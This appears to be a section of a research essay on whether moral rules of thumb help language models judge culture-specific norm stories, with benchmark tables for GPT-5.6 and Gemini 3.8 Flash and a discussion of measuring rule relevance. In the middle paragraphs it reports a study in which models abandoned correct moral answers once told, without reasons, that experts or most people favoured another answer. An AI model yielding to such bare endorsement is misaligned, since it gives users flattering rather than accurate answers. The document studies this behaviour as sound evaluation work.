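Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran this test on two recent commercial models in November 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all the stories, and on only those in which someone breaks a norm:

| Model and stories | Rule of thumb | Value and country | Country only |
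|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, all stories | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.6, violations | 96.2 | 73.9 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, violations | 96.9 | 96.0 | 91.4 |

The results for all stories exaggerate what the rules add. In about 30% of the stories the correct answer is "Neither", because the accompanying rule is irrelevant to the story. One such rule is about dressing neatly, while the story is about greeting a host and thanking her. A model given only the name of a country has no way to detect that the rule is irrelevant, and Gemini got none of these stories right in that condition.

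The violations are a better guide to whether a rule of thumb adds information. GPT-5.6 recognized 62.3% of them from the country alone, 73.9% with the abstract value and 96.2% with the rule, so the specific rule helped this model much more than the abstract value did. Gemini already recognized 91.4% from the country alone, which left little room for either the value or the rule to help. A rule that is informative for one current model can therefore be close to a platitude for another.

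Some of this gain also results from how the stories were made. GPT-4 wrote them from the norms, with instructions to make each character follow or break a norm, and Rao and colleagues say that providing the rule reduces the task to checking whether one text follows from another. But the norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on interviews with members of each community. A model given only "Egypt" could therefore have learned the right answer, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in Moral Stories.

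People who know a culture also seem to need the rule less. Graduate students from India, China and South Korea each judged 12 stories about their own countries, given only the value and the country, and their majority answers were right 91.6% of the time. Two other students, who were given the rules, reached 95.6% on a larger and more varied sample. The first group was tiny, so the comparison is only suggestive.

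A correct change of verdict doesn't prove that a model learned anything from a rule. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models moral questions from ETHICS, then told them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason. The models abandoned 37.1% of their correct answers when the endorsed answer was wrong, and corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers when it was right. They were more selective on factual questions, abandoning 31.8% of their correct answers and correcting 40.2% of their wrong ones.

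These results need some caution because the models are older ones, such as GPT-4o, and before any pressure they answered only about half of the two-option moral questions correctly. That is suspiciously low for a dataset of clear cases, so the question format may have caused some of the errors. Still, "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" expresses disapproval as well as describing an act. An experiment on what rules add should therefore include a control sentence such as "Most people disapprove of this", to measure how much of the effect comes from the disapproval alone.

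### Picking out the feature that matters

A defender of rules of thumb can say that all these measurements are beside the point, because a rule shows which feature of a case matters even when the verdict is obvious. The four rules about punching a friend who stole, for example, direct attention to the injury, the theft, the friendship and the wish for revenge, even though nobody needs them to learn that punching people is generally wrong.

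This defence works when the feature would change the verdict on another case. Suppose a tenant runs a blender without its lid at 5am, and a reader is already 95% sure that this is wrong. "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" might raise the reader's probability to 0.97, and so might "It's dangerous to run a blender without a lid." Each rule adds 0.03 bits about this case. Now suppose the tenant does the same thing at noon, when everyone is up. A reader who has learned that the noise was the problem will be inclined to excuse the tenant, but a reader who has learned about the lid won't. If the danger is what matters, the rule about the lid might raise a reader's probability of the right verdict at noon from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. To measure what a rule adds, researchers should vary the case and score the verdicts on all the variants.

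On this view, even "It is rude to be selfish" has some value. If a man eats his flatmates' cake, the rule directs attention to what he took from them rather than to the effect on his own health. It helps much less in deciding whether eating the last slice would also be selfish after everyone else had had two.

The defence is weaker when people choose the feature after reaching the verdict. Almost any act has some feature that a rule could condemn and another that a rule could excuse. The rule about revenge and the ban on injury both pick out real features of the punch, but neither shows which feature should decide the verdict.

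To benefit from the feature, a reader must also be able to recognize when a rule is relevant, whether or not someone broke it. Singh and colleagues tested this by asking models only whether the rule applied to the story. A rule about leaving food on the plate is equally relevant to a guest who leaves some and a guest who doesn't, so the answers shouldn't depend on what the guest did. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the differences were less than one percentage point. Five small open models, however, wrongly answered that the rule didn't apply 37.8 percentage points more often, on average, when the character had broken it. They apparently treated broken rules as irrelevant ones. When one of them, Gemma 4, had to write a short reason before answering, its difference fell from 56 points to 15.
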